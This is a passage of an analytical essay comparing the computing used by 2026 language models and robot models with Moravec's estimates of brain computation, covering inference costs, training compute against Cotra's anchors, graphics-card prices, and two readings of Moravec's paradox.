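2 × 104 billion × 6,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations,

or about 12 seconds of a brain's work at 100 TRIPS. A 1-MIPS computer would need 40 years.

Harder tasks cost more. Artificial Analysis paid an average of $2.11 per task to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its main set of tests, which include research-level physics and office work. At $10 per million tokens, $2.11 buys 211,000 tokens of writing, or 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Reading costs a fifth as much per token, so if all the money went on fresh input, the number of operations would be five times higher. A machine running at 100 TRIPS would take 7 minutes to do the lower number of operations and 37 minutes to do the higher.

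According to its launch announcement, Kimi K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of relations between the properties of neutron stars. It checked more than 20 papers against one another, found errors in published formulas, wrote 3,000 lines of code and tested over 300 models of dense matter. Moonshot AI estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks. If the model wrote continuously at 77 tokens per second, it used about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A brain at 100 TRIPS performs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in a 40-hour week.

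| Task | Model's operations | Person's time | Brain's operations at 100 TRIPS | Brain's operations at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron-star relations | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1–2 weeks | 1.4–2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4–2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| One physics calculation from TheoPhysEval | 6 × 10¹⁶ | up to a day | up to 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | up to 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The second row is for GPT-6 Astra, whose size is secret. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested it on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. The figure of 6 × 10¹⁶ is the amount of computing needed to produce $3 worth of output from Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could be several times too high or too low.

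By this measure, the models need between a fiftieth and a few thousandths of the brain's operations for the same job. This comparison counts the whole brain, including the parts that handle balance and vision rather than physics. If only 1% of the brain's computing went into the neutron-star problem, a brain at 100 TRIPS would use about as many operations as the model did, to within a factor of two or three. The company also chose its own example, and the model may have run as several copies at once or spent part of the two hours waiting for its code to run.

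### What the models could and could not do in late 2026

The physics test is one of several signs that language models had reached expert level on well-defined problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

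Results on more famous problems followed. The startup Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model that is not public, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), its system found the proof on the third day of a run. The Riemann hypothesis was also proved in November with the help of AI. In early December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar describes in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). These results may have taken far more computing than the physics calculations, because a system that runs for days can have thousands of copies exploring different ideas. The published accounts don't give the total computing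 used.

The results were different for ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

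A mathematical proof has a clear goal, and a checker can verify it. Judging which of twenty findings is most important is closer to what Moravec called common sense, which he grouped with perception among the abilities that need a lot of computing power. The 16 TRIPS in the worked example are therefore enough for some kinds of expert reasoning, but they have not yet been shown to be enough for everything a researcher does at a desk.

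### What training took

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the forward pass and roughly four for working out how to adjust the weights. Moonshot AI has published both numbers for an earlier model. *Kimi K2* (2025) has 32 billion active parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens before its final stages of training, which gives

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

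A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, which Cotra and Erdil count as a lifetime of learning. Training Kimi K2 took about three times as many.

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit includes the later stages of training, according to the discussion that backslashN started. Nesov points out there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

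| Model or comparison | Operations | Lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| π0, a robot model | 6 × 10²² | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2, before its final stages | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 100 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ |

The lifetime anchor, at the bottom of Cotra's range, has come closest, within a factor of a few hundred. Her evolution anchor is off by at least 14 powers of ten. These comparisons assume that the models count as a success, which is true for mathematics but not yet for the whole of a person's work. They also leave out the failed experiments that came before each training run. The models also learned from far more words than a person does. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for thirty years would get through about 330 million, while Kimi K2 learned from the equivalent of more than 11 trillion.

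Progress came from better methods as well as more computing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three Claude models that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. On Anthropic's own index of ability, they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises solving problems and training strengthens whatever worked. In o3's case this included learning to reason at length before answering, which raises the number of operations per task without enlarging the network. Kaplan attributes the modest training totals to fast progress in algorithms. Moravec and McCarthy could each have cited that as support, because better programs reduced the need for computing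 power but researchers used a great deal of it to find them.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec expected 100 TRIPS to cost $1,000 by about 2030. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card, went on sale in January 2025 for $999. Its rated speed is about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks use.

| | TRIPS | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's requirement for a human equivalent | 100 | 100 million |
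| RTX 5080, at its launch price | 110 | 16,000 |
| $1,000 worth of a Jetson AGX Thor, at its launch price | 74 | 37,000 |
| Desktop processor with 16 cores | about 0.3 | – |

For neural networks, the speed forecast came true about five years early. The card also needs a computer, which costs several hundred dollars more, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth about twice as much as in 2026. The forecast hasn't come true for other programs. A processor with sixteen cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, reaches 0.32 TRIPS, about a three-hundredth of the target. Moravec meant a general-purpose computer. A graphics card is less specialised than Deep Blue was, since neural networks can do many different jobs, but it is slow at programs whose steps must run one after another.

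The memory forecast was far too high. At one megabyte per MIPS, $1,000 should now buy about 100 million megabytes, but it buys only 1/6,000 to 1/2,700 of that in the memory these chips use. One conversation with Kimi K3.1 Pro would use a seventh of an RTX 5080's computing power, but holding the model's weights would take 88 of these cards, which would cost about $88,000. Together the cards would perform nearly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 600 times what the conversation needs.

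### Two readings

One reading is that events have borne Moravec out. Machines reached expert level in mathematics and physics before any robot could clean a whole kitchen. Erdil predicted that order in 2024. The pattern even appears within Kimi K3, which accepts pictures as well as text. On Moonshot AI's figures it answers 93.5% of the questions correctly in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but scores only 58.5 on the company's own test of basic visual perception. (The two scales are not strictly comparable.)

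This supports the claim that perception and movement are harder to program. It gives less support to Moravec's view of how AI would reach human-level reasoning. He expected a line of robots to match lizards, mice and monkeys first, but language models skipped those stages. They could do so partly because they learned from text by people who can see and move. If reasoning depends on sensorimotor knowledge, as Moravec believed, the models may have acquired much of the result indirectly through that text.

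On the other reading, the assumption that seeing and moving set the computing requirement was backwards. Expert reasoning first ran on racks of linked accelerators, after training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more, whereas robots see, walk and handle objects with a chip they can carry. A network that controls walking without vision needs about 3 MIPS, a five-millionth of what Kimi K3.1 Pro uses. The part of Kimi K3 that only processes images has 401 million parameters, less than half a percent of the number active for each token, although the main network must then interpret its output.

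The figures support this second reading for memory and training. Kimi K3 uses about 200 times as much memory as π0, and even its smaller predecessor took 50 times as many operations to train. In running speed, the two kinds of model are within a factor of two, at 16 and 10 TRIPS. Neither number is a minimum for matching human performance. Kimi K3.1 Pro stores facts about thousands of subjects that a physicist doesn't need, and π0 still handles objects much worse than a person, so nobody knows how much computing power human-level handling will require.

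The most direct evidence would come from a robot that can do housework in an unfamiliar home as well as a person. If it runs on a portable chip at 10 to 100 TRIPS, then seeing and moving don't set the requirement, because a language model doing desk work already uses that much. If it needs 10¹⁵ operations per second or more, even when good data are plentiful, then Moravec was right that seeing and moving set the computing requirement, as well as that they are difficult.

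Researchers could get a partial answer sooner with simulated robots. A simulator can pause while a network runs, so they could train networks of very different sizes on the same demonstrations and let each take as long as it needs to compute a movement. If success keeps rising with size, robots lack computing power, but if it levels off early, they lack data or better methods.

The answer also depends on how far reasoning models can shrink. A model with a billion active parameters, writing at the speed of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need about 0.15 TRIPS. If a model that small could do a physicist's calculations without a much longer chain of reasoning, then reasoning would take little computing power, and the data centres of 2026 would need so much mostly because the first working method was inefficient.
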